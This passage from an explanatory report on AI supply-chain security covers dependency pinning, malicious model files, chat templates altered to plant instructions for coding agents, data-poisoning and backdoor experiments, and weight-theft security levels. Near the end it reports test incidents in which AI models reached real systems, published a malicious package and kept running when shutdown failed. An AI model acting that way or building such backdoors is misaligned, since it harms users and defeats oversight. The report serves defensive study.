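Pinning prevents an installer from automatically installing a new malicious release. It would have protected LiteLLM users who had pinned an earlier version and didn't update on the day of the attack. It doesn't protect someone who pins the malicious version, and it keeps old vulnerabilities in place until someone changes the pin.

A version number is also only a name, and it can be moved to different code, as happened with the Trivy tags. Pinning to a *hash*, a fingerprint calculated from the contents, is stronger because changed code no longer matches. Aqua Security advises pinning GitHub add-ons to the hash of a *commit*, a recorded state of the code. For packages, a *lock file* can record the exact version and hash of every dependency, including transitive ones.

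Lock files protect the application that uses them, but they don't protect users of a published library, because the installer chooses the library's dependency versions again. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that directly depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed. Tools outside the project also need their dependencies pinned, since the FutureSearch engineer's project had a safe version of LiteLLM but the editor plugin did not.

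### Waiting before installing

A *cooldown* makes the installer ignore releases until they reach a certain age, such as three days. Most of the malicious releases described in this section disappeared much sooner.

| Malicious release | Time available |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | About 2.5 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | About 3.3 hours |
| telnyx | About 3.7 hours |
| `mistralai` 2.4.6 | Between 2 and 4 hours |
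| trivy-action's moved tags | About 12 hours |

OpenAI had begun introducing a cooldown before the May attack, but the two affected devices didn't have it yet. The company says the cooldown would have prevented the download.

A cooldown depends on someone else finding the malware in time. The FutureSearch engineer noticed the malware because a bug in it crashed the laptop, and better-written malware might have stayed hidden for longer. If everyone waited three days, there would be fewer such accidental discoveries. But researchers can scan new uploads without installing them as users do, and PyPI already relies on such researchers. A cooldown also fails against malware that stays dormant until the cooldown ends. It could also fail against moved tags if the installer trusts the date on the code, since attackers can copy the original dates onto altered versions, as they did with trivy-action.

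Waiting also delays fixes, and attackers may exploit a flaw in the meantime. PyPI therefore recommends combining cooldowns with a vulnerability scanner. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default.

### Signatures and build provenance

A digital signature lets users detect changes made to a package on a registry or in transit. It doesn't show that the package is safe, and an attacker who has the private key can sign malware.

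*Provenance* is more specific because it is a signed record of which pipeline built a file, from which repository and with which instructions. If users had required provenance from LiteLLM's normal pipeline in March, their installers would have rejected the direct uploads. Similarly, GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records that the malicious `mistralai` release had no matching commit or run of the release pipeline, which normally uses PyPI's *Trusted Publishing*.

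With Trusted Publishing, the registry gives an approved pipeline a short-lived token, so the project doesn't need to store a permanent password. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. If the project had switched to Trusted Publishing and revoked its PyPI password, the stolen copy would have been useless, but the attackers also controlled the chief executive's GitHub account and might have found a way to start the pipeline. Mistral's case suggests that Trusted Publishing doesn't help much while another way to upload remains open.

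The TanStack attackers got their malware through the approved pipeline. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains the attack in three steps:

1. An outsider proposed a change to the code. A misconfigured check ran the proposed code with the trusted repository's privileges.
2. That code put malicious files into a *cache*, a store of downloaded packages that the release pipeline later reused.
3. When the pipeline ran, the malicious files read its short-lived publishing token from memory and used it at once.

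The resulting packages had valid provenance that correctly identified TanStack's repository and pipeline, so checking that the expected pipeline had built them would not have revealed anything wrong. ChainDrop also began with a subverted release pipeline, and its first malicious release went out through Trusted Publishing.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that sets requirements for release pipelines. At Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the provenance. This stops an impostor from claiming that a package came from someone else's repository. It doesn't expose an attacker who registers an invented package name, because the provenance can accurately list the attacker's own repository.

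Build Level 3 adds isolation. One build must not be able to alter another's cache or environment, and a build's code must not be able to reach the signing key. npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. SLSA says a Level 3 system would have blocked the cache poisoning in the TanStack attack, and that is a fair reading of its requirements. Level 3 wouldn't have corrected the misconfigured check that let the outsider in, and it can't detect malicious code that the maintainers have accepted into the repository. On GitHub, moving to Level 3 also means trusting whoever controls a shared build procedure.

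A simpler warning sign was that both pipeline runs that published the malicious TanStack packages failed, because a test had found a problem. An alert for any package published during a failed run could have caught the malicious packages within minutes, though more careful attackers would have let the run finish normally.

### Rebuilding packages and listing their contents

If a build is reproducible, an independent rebuilder can detect malware that provenance does not reveal, like the malware at TanStack, because a clean build of the same source would not contain it. After the March attack, LiteLLM similarly compared 20 of its earlier PyPI releases with the source code on GitHub, and all of them matched.

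Rebuilding doesn't expose malware that is already in the source, because both builds would include it. It can also miss tampering if the rebuilder uses the same compromised tool, as Malka and colleagues found with `strip`. Comparing the builds protects users only if it happens before they install the package. SLSA suggests that users could instead download packages from a trusted rebuilder. This removes their dependence on the original pipeline but makes them equally dependent on the rebuilder.

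A *software bill of materials* is a list of the components in a piece of software and their versions. After the warning about LiteLLM, a company with accurate lists could quickly search them for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, although the lists themselves don't block attacks. A list for the parental-leave chatbot would probably not include the scanner that its pipeline ran or the plugins in its developers' editors. A company that searched only those lists could conclude that it was unaffected while a developer's stolen cloud credentials still worked.

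## Model files and the data behind them

A lock file can fix the version of every package in the parental-leave chatbot but still leave out the model, which is its largest download. A company that runs an open model downloads a folder of weights, settings files and sometimes Python code from a hub such as Hugging Face.

The folder can do harm in two ways. Hidden code can run on the company's machine when a program loads the model, before anyone has asked it a question. The weights can also make the model misbehave when it answers, even if the folder contains no hostile code. A safer file format can stop hidden code from running, but it can't protect against bad weights, because the harmful behaviour is stored in the same numbers as the useful behaviour.

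### Model files that run code

Many developers save models in pickle, the Python format behind the ShadowMQ flaw in inference servers. When Python loads a pickle file, it carries out the instructions in the file. Most are harmless, such as "store this number", but some import a function from any library on the machine, and others call that function with arguments from the file.

Genuine models need these instructions, for example to call the function that arranges raw bytes into a grid of weights. An attacker can use them to import a function that runs operating-system commands. The model may then finish loading and work normally, so the user has no reason to suspect an attack.

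In February 2024, researchers reported about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran hostile code when loaded. Safer formats already existed, but pickle, a format that can run code on loading, is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

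### What scanners miss

A model scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and compares the imported functions with lists of safe and dangerous ones. But harmless and malicious files can import the same function. For example, many image-recognition models in the YOLO family and some attacks both use `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name.

Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, on harmless models. It flagged 177 of the 697 it could read, about 25%. Most of these models came from a group for which Hugging Face had no scan result, so the rate may not be typical. The researchers also inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious.

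Scanners miss attacks too. Machine-learning frameworks can unpack pickle data from archives that a scanner can't open, and none of the three scanners tested could read seven such examples. In 2024, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* found that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 38% of 13,466 files saved by unsafe methods, mainly because it checked only for pickle.

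DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, loads a file the way the framework would but simulates the risky instructions. It then gives the suspicious steps to a language model, which judges their purpose. In a test, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The malicious files used attacks the researchers already knew about, so DITTO may do worse on new ones. An attacker might also hide text in a file to mislead the language model.

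If one file in 1,000 were malicious, cutting a scanner's false-alarm rate from 25% to 0.7% would reduce the number of false alarms for each real one from about 250 to about seven.

Developers often use flagged models anyway. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged and found 3,757 of them (22%) in the code of at least one open-source project. None of the recurring code patterns they found around these models included a check of where a model came from. Scanners often raise false alarms, so many of the flagged models are probably harmless, and the 22% doesn't measure how many dangerous models people use. But it does suggest that even correct warnings might not do much to stop developers from using a model.

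A *restricted loader* blocks any function outside an approved list, instead of reporting risky ones. This is safer but less convenient. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which one such loader, PickleBall, refused to load 51 of 252 harmless models.

### What safetensors does and does not fix

A file in the *safetensors* format starts with a list that includes the name, shape and position of each block of numbers in the model, followed by the numbers themselves. It has no instructions for importing or calling a function, so the loader has nothing to run. The loader also rejects any file in which the listed blocks don't exactly fill the space after the list.

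GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, also stores data instead of instructions, but programs that load it ignore anything after the last block. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Two of them contained a Windows program, hidden after the weights, for remotely controlling a computer.

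The hidden program couldn't start by itself, so the attacker changed the *chat template*, a small script that arranges a conversation into the text a model reads. The new template added an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would have started the hidden program if a user had copied and run it. In the other three models, a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template insert a fake instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script.

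Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November 2026. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one of the files was still available that day from Ollama's model library, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file without downloading it, by matching its hash to the one Düzgün had published.

The safetensors format would have kept out the hidden Windows program but not the altered chat templates, because models in that format also have chat templates, usually in a separate file.

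An attacker can also put malicious Python code in a model's repository, which the weight format doesn't prevent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model whose settings file pointed to an attacker's code. Anyone who loaded the model with the option to trust remote code would have run that code before the program read any weights. An AI agent built the malware, and its first test run published the agent's own keys. Hugging Face showed no warning for a later upload from the same account, which contained no weights, but it disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day.

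The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, recommends model file formats that can't run code and says they rarely have significant downsides. That is good advice, but users also need to leave the remote-code option off and review changes to chat templates as carefully as changes to code.

### What a hash can't show

A model with a *backdoor* in its weights behaves normally until its input contains a particular *trigger*, such as an unusual phrase. Nobody can find a backdoor by reading the weights, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger. A hash identifies a file exactly, as in the Ollama case, but it can't show whether the model has a backdoor.

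Independent rebuilds can expose tampering with ordinary software, but they don't work for training. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs do many additions in parallel and not always in the same order. Over millions of training steps, the tiny differences add up to different weights.

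If an auditor repeats the training and gets a different hash, the developer may still be honest. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that developers publish a model's components and build instructions so that users can recreate the model and verify it with a checksum. That can work for steps such as converting a file to another format, but not for most large training runs.

### Four gaps in the supply chain

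Cesarano and Monperrus call this the *verifiability* gap, meaning that outsiders can't confirm that a model is what its producer claims. For example, an intruder in a developer's training cluster could produce a backdoored model that still comes with valid signed records. They propose splitting the pipeline so that outsiders could check the repeatable steps, such as cleaning the data and packaging the model, by comparing hashes. Only the training would then need signed evidence, perhaps from protected hardware, that the developer followed a stated procedure.

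*Versioning* means being able to record a set of compatible components and restore it later. Suppose the chatbot's engineers upgrade the model that converts text into lists of numbers but forget to rebuild the document index. The old and new lists aren't comparable, so the search returns poor passages without reporting an error. Cesarano and Monperrus want a lock file for the whole system, recording the versions of the model, index, prompts and filters. If an outside provider runs the model, the provider would also have to keep the old version available.

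*Observability* means being able to notice a change in behaviour and find its cause. In the researchers' example, a system's answers get worse during a fortnight in which its operators re-index the documents, tighten a filter and edit the standing instructions. The system still runs as fast as before and reports no errors. The researchers propose labelling every answer with the versions of the components that produced it, and watching for shifts in measures such as how often the model refuses.

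*Traceability* is the ability to list everything that went into a model and everything later made from it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. The Observatory recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible, but nobody had a full list of those models. Cesarano and Monperrus propose signed statements that pass along the supply chain and disclose a model's origins without revealing trade secrets. They expect that regulation or contracts will have to force some disclosures, since companies may fear legal liability for what they reveal.

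Most of these remedies are still research proposals, and the examples of poor versioning and observability are accidents, not attacks. But a team that can't trace a drop in quality to its own edit probably can't trace one to an intruder's edit either.

### Model signing in 2026

Model signing is much closer to everyday use. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the accompanying standard that June.

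The signing software calculates a hash for every file in a model's folder and lists the hashes in a *manifest*, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The developer then signs the manifest. With the signing service Sigstore, the developer doesn't have to guard a permanent key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a certificate that is tied to the identity of a person or an automated job and lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log records each signature, so a company can notice if an insider signs a model in its name.

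NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has worked with Google's model hub, Kaggle, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. Signing at upload protects a model only from that point on. If an intruder altered the file on the author's computer beforehand, the hub would sign the altered version.

Signing a model during training closes that opening. Google (2025) says users can then trust the model as long as nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, but that is a large assumption. Even if it holds, the signature doesn't show whether the training data was poisoned. Signatures also help only if people check them.

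### Microsoft's storage link

An ordinary mistake at Microsoft shows why such checks are useful. In June 2023, researchers at Wiz found that Microsoft's AI research staff had published a link on GitHub for downloading image-recognition models. The link contained an access token for the company's cloud storage that should have opened one set of files but opened the entire storage account. The account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers. Microsoft revoked the token two days after Wiz reported it and said that no customer data had been exposed. Wiz published the case that September.

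Besides exposing private files, the token also let its holder change and delete files, and it was set to expire in 2051. Because the models were in a pickle-based format, an attacker could have replaced them with versions that ran code on the machines of people who downloaded them from Microsoft's link. The attacker could also have swapped in backdoored weights. Wiz reported no sign that anyone had done either.

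A token limited to reading one folder would have prevented all this. If Microsoft had signed the models with a key kept outside the storage account, users who checked the signatures could at least have detected a replacement.

### From web pages to training data

Attackers can also influence a model without access to any of the developer's systems, by changing web pages that end up in its training data. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 how attackers could tamper with widely used datasets this way.

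Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. Whoever trains a model on one has to download the images, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. Cesarano and Monperrus put the price of a practical attack like this at $60.

The other method relied on the timing of edits to Wikipedia. Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the site, not the live version. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but if an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot reaches it, the snapshot keeps the edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way.

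These demonstrations showed that an attacker could get text and images into training sets, but not how much poisoned data an attacker would need to compromise a large language model. In most earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that the amount was a fixed percentage of the training data. If that percentage were 0.1%, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each to poison a training set of 260 billion tokens.

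### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that a few hundred documents were enough to poison a language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and twice as many tokens per parameter.

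The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They trained 72 models, three for each combination of settings.

The researchers found that 100 documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size. They measured the effect by *perplexity*, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

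Two things may explain why extra clean data didn't weaken the poison's effect. The researchers point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. The trigger is also rare in clean text, so training on more of it would seldom teach the model a different response to the trigger.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught models to refuse harmful requests was enough for a success rate of over 90%.

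The result is narrower than it seems from the headline number. Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and not very useful to most attackers. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

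### Harder targets and realistic routes

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a much more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to create an agent that would download and run an attacker's script when given a trigger. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data.

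One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. With this trigger and 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so on 10.5%. The poisoned models almost never issued the command without a trigger and did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

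The most effective documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, for example in a note about a software update, rather than showing an agent obeying the trigger. With the file-path trigger, poisoned sample conversations succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts.

This attack needed far more than 250 documents. A rate of 0.1% was about half a million documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare string, the success rate fell to 1.4%, though they tested this in only one training run. The 250-document result therefore does not show that 250 documents are enough to produce any behaviour an attacker might want. The success rate rose with model size, but a 4-billion-parameter model is much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues.

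Other researchers measured how hard it is to get poison into the data in the first place. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of 181,857 web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to clean training data. The overall chance for a random page was therefore

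$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

To get 250 comments into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which is easy to automate. But the comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough.

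Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models became biased, but later training on clean conversations removed more of the bias from larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, and less than 15% at 709 million. This is the opposite of the trend Hu and colleagues found. One possible reason is that clean conversations offer many chances to correct a general bias but hardly any to correct a response to a specific trigger.

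### Poisoning a document store

The parental-leave chatbot can give a false answer even if its model is perfect, because it takes its facts from the company's documents. An attacker who can add a page to the document store can change the answer without retraining the model. The page can state the wrong number of weeks and doesn't need to contain hidden instructions, as it would in a prompt injection attack.

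The search returns the passages closest to the question, so an attacker can guess a likely question and copy its wording into a false passage. If the search returns five passages from a store of 100,000, five well-written false ones could displace the real policy. They have to outrank only the few passages on that subject, so a larger store offers little protection.

Operators often refresh these stores automatically, so a false page can take effect within hours. But a false page is much easier to remove than a backdoor in the weights, because operators can delete it and rebuild the index if they can work out which page caused the wrong answer.

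### Filters, hashes, access and provenance

Filtering makes poisoning harder. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 25,000. The quality filters in the comment study, which weren't designed for security, multiplied the attacker's work by about 18. But a stricter filter discards more good text. If it wrongly removed 1% of a billion documents, the developer would lose ten million of them.

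Filters also work better on some kinds of poisoned data than on others. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting the training text with a language model, which some developers do to improve the text's quality, removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. Filters have very little to detect in the plain factual statements that Hu and colleagues used.

Hashes and access controls depend on where the attacker makes the change.

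| Attack | Does a published hash reveal it? | Does access control prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an expired domain | Yes, if the dataset's makers hashed the original content | No |
| Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot | No, the snapshot already contains the edit | Hardly, because almost anyone can edit |
| Posting comments across the web | No | Only where site owners restrict comments |
| Replacing a file in cloud storage | Yes, if the attacker can't replace the hash too | Yes |
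| Adding a false page to a document store | No, if the store accepts new pages routinely | Yes, unless the attacker is allowed to add pages |

Even where a strict hash check catches poisoned images, it can also discard harmless ones that a website has resized, because resizing changes the hash.

Provenance records, which show where each document came from and who changed it, are most useful after an attack and rarely stop one by themselves. A developer who learns that someone bought a particular domain can use them to find out which datasets include its pages and which models were trained on them. The records can also support a rule, such as admitting only pages from approved authors to the chatbot's document store. That rule is practical for a company's leave policies but not for billions of web pages.

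Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data, and that checking an agent's actions before they run is more practical. A sandbox or a list of permitted commands can stop an agent from downloading an attacker's script, whatever triggered the download. But these measures wouldn't catch a model that had learned to prefer Boeing to Airbus, because its only action is to write an ordinary sentence.

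## Model weights and test environments at AI developers

If the parental-leave chatbot runs an open model and someone copies its weights, the company loses nothing, because anyone can download them. Developers of the strongest closed models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have much more to lose. A training run can take months and a vast amount of computing power, but the resulting weights can be copied like any other file. At 16 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief still needs accelerators to run the model, but doesn't have to pay for training.

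The thief also escapes most of the model's protections, because they apply only when the developer hosts the model. On the developer's servers, separate programs block dangerous requests and look for misuse, and the developer can close a customer's account. The stolen weights keep the refusals that the model learned in training, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. The developer can't recall a copied model the way it can replace a leaked key within minutes.

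### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* for the research organisation RAND. They sorted 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, undermining the access controls, bypassing them altogether, attacks specific to AI, gaining access to data or networks, physical access, supply-chain attacks, and recruiting or coercing people. As Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains, they also estimated how feasible each method was for different kinds of attacker. (Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is the security company of one of the co-authors.)

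The report's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) each correspond to an attacker that a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional taking an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
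| SL4 | Leading state-level organisations, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The steps between security levels are very uneven. The attacker at SL5 has 1,000 times the budget of the attacker at SL3, so a developer at SL3 is less than three-fifths of the way to SL5.

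Much of the report's advice was to keep few copies of the weights and store them on tightly controlled machines that few people can use. SecurityWeek reported at the time that the researchers doubted current methods could secure future models that have to interact with the internet. Nevo and colleagues described SL5 as "currently not possible" and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

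### The levels developers have reached

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the security newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. This is an outside estimate rather than an audit, but it fits the other evidence fairly well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to the research ideas behind a model, which are harder to protect than weights because some of them can be explained in a brief conversation. The RAND researchers thought most frontier developers might already be taking the measures for the lower levels.

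SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, but Anthropic's written standard is weaker on this point. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. This change is substantial on RAND's scale, because an employee with access to the weights doesn't have to break in, though Anthropic (2026) calls it minor in its changelog. Anthropic had planned some controls to hinder such an employee, including temporary access that requires a colleague's approval and decoy weights to detect anyone who accesses them.

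The publicly known breaches required far fewer resources than a state has. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in March 2026 researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open at public web addresses, including a draft announcement of a new model. The next month, according to attacksurfaceai, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach that model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the day Anthropic released it to a limited set of organisations.

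These accounts describe stolen information and unauthorised use, not stolen weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut off the group that gained access to Mythos Preview, which it could not have done if the group had its own copy of the weights.

The highest security level requires measures that a developer can't add quickly. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which developers must plan years ahead. The standard has 43 controls and aims for 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, including people from AI companies, chip makers and data centres, who are working on such a standard. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues for a national effort.

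One planned control is a physical limit on how much data can leave the area that holds the weights. A thief could copy two terabytes (16 trillion bits) in under four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need 185 days at one megabit per second. Sending answers to users requires far less capacity than a gigabit connection provides. A service that generates a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 32 megabits per second. If the link were capped at that rate, a thief who used 1% of it to avoid notice would need about 19 months.

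The limit would also slow researchers, who sometimes need to move weights between sites. The standard would require large transfers to be made on encrypted drives.

### What the developers promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of risk. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections but made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry.

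The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons or that could automate AI research. Anthropic itself promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections. Before its models can automate AI research, it also plans to do ambitious security research and build a system that logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for threats.

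Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one careful developer paused while others continued. The company still promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of goals and grades itself on them. One goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of its data centres because it was building more of its own. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that public goals are not commitments and that Anthropic itself decides whether its safety arguments are good enough.

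OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. An internal group recommends what counts as sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice.

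In August 2026, OpenAI decided it needed to go beyond this framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: its models had broken into another company's systems in July, and preliminary evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers models in outside use and only some risks from internal use. The break-in mainly involved a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

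Google DeepMind also used RAND's scale in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended security of about SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Like Anthropic, it argued that such measures would protect society only if other developers adopted them too.

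The published evidence is much less detailed than the promises. In Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, the section on notable security controls is about one page out of more than 100. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, and its policy provides for outside reviewers who can see more. But the yearly outside review it promises checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures and does not test whether the security works.

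Anthropic now signs the tokens that pass between its internal systems to detect tampering, and this has caught one harmless fault. OpenAI has published detailed timelines of its own failures. This evidence shows that particular controls worked or failed, but it doesn't let an outsider place either company on RAND's scale.

### Simulated tests on the real internet

Developers test whether a new model can hack by having it attack a fictional target, usually with the released product's safeguards switched off. The network configuration is then the main barrier between the model and computers outside the test.

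In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that this barrier had been missing in some of its tests. By September, the company had found a fourth incident. The same outside partner had built all the exercises involved. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Across seven test runs, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 systems installed it.

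Anthropic believes these incidents would not have happened if the partner's environments had been isolated as intended. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their targets were real.

Anthropic also found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Anyone who stole the weights would run the model without those filters too, so the incidents give some idea of the danger from theft.

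Anthropic took weeks to work out which tests had been online. It first searched about 141,000 records of test runs, but its AI-run search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. One of those runs contained the fourth incident, which happened in January but was discovered only in August. The company then searched about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found no further cases of similar severity. A log of outgoing connections at the edge of the test network would have been a more direct way to identify the tests that had been online.

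Anthropic has since hardened its own test environments, extended its monitoring and set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards. Some tests need internet access and can't be fully isolated, so their operators have to rely on monitoring and on blocking harmful actions as they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

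### OpenAI's pauses and repairs

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the test environment was meant to be offline but used a shared internal software-package service, which had a route to the internet.

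That service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day. But the company did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI then stopped its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume, and for two weeks it paused one form of training on the models it planned to release. It strengthened the sandboxes around code written by models and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It designed the new network controls so that one compromised program or service could not open a path to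 the internet on its own.

Despite the new controls, a model in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September through the environment's DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's August rules gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work.

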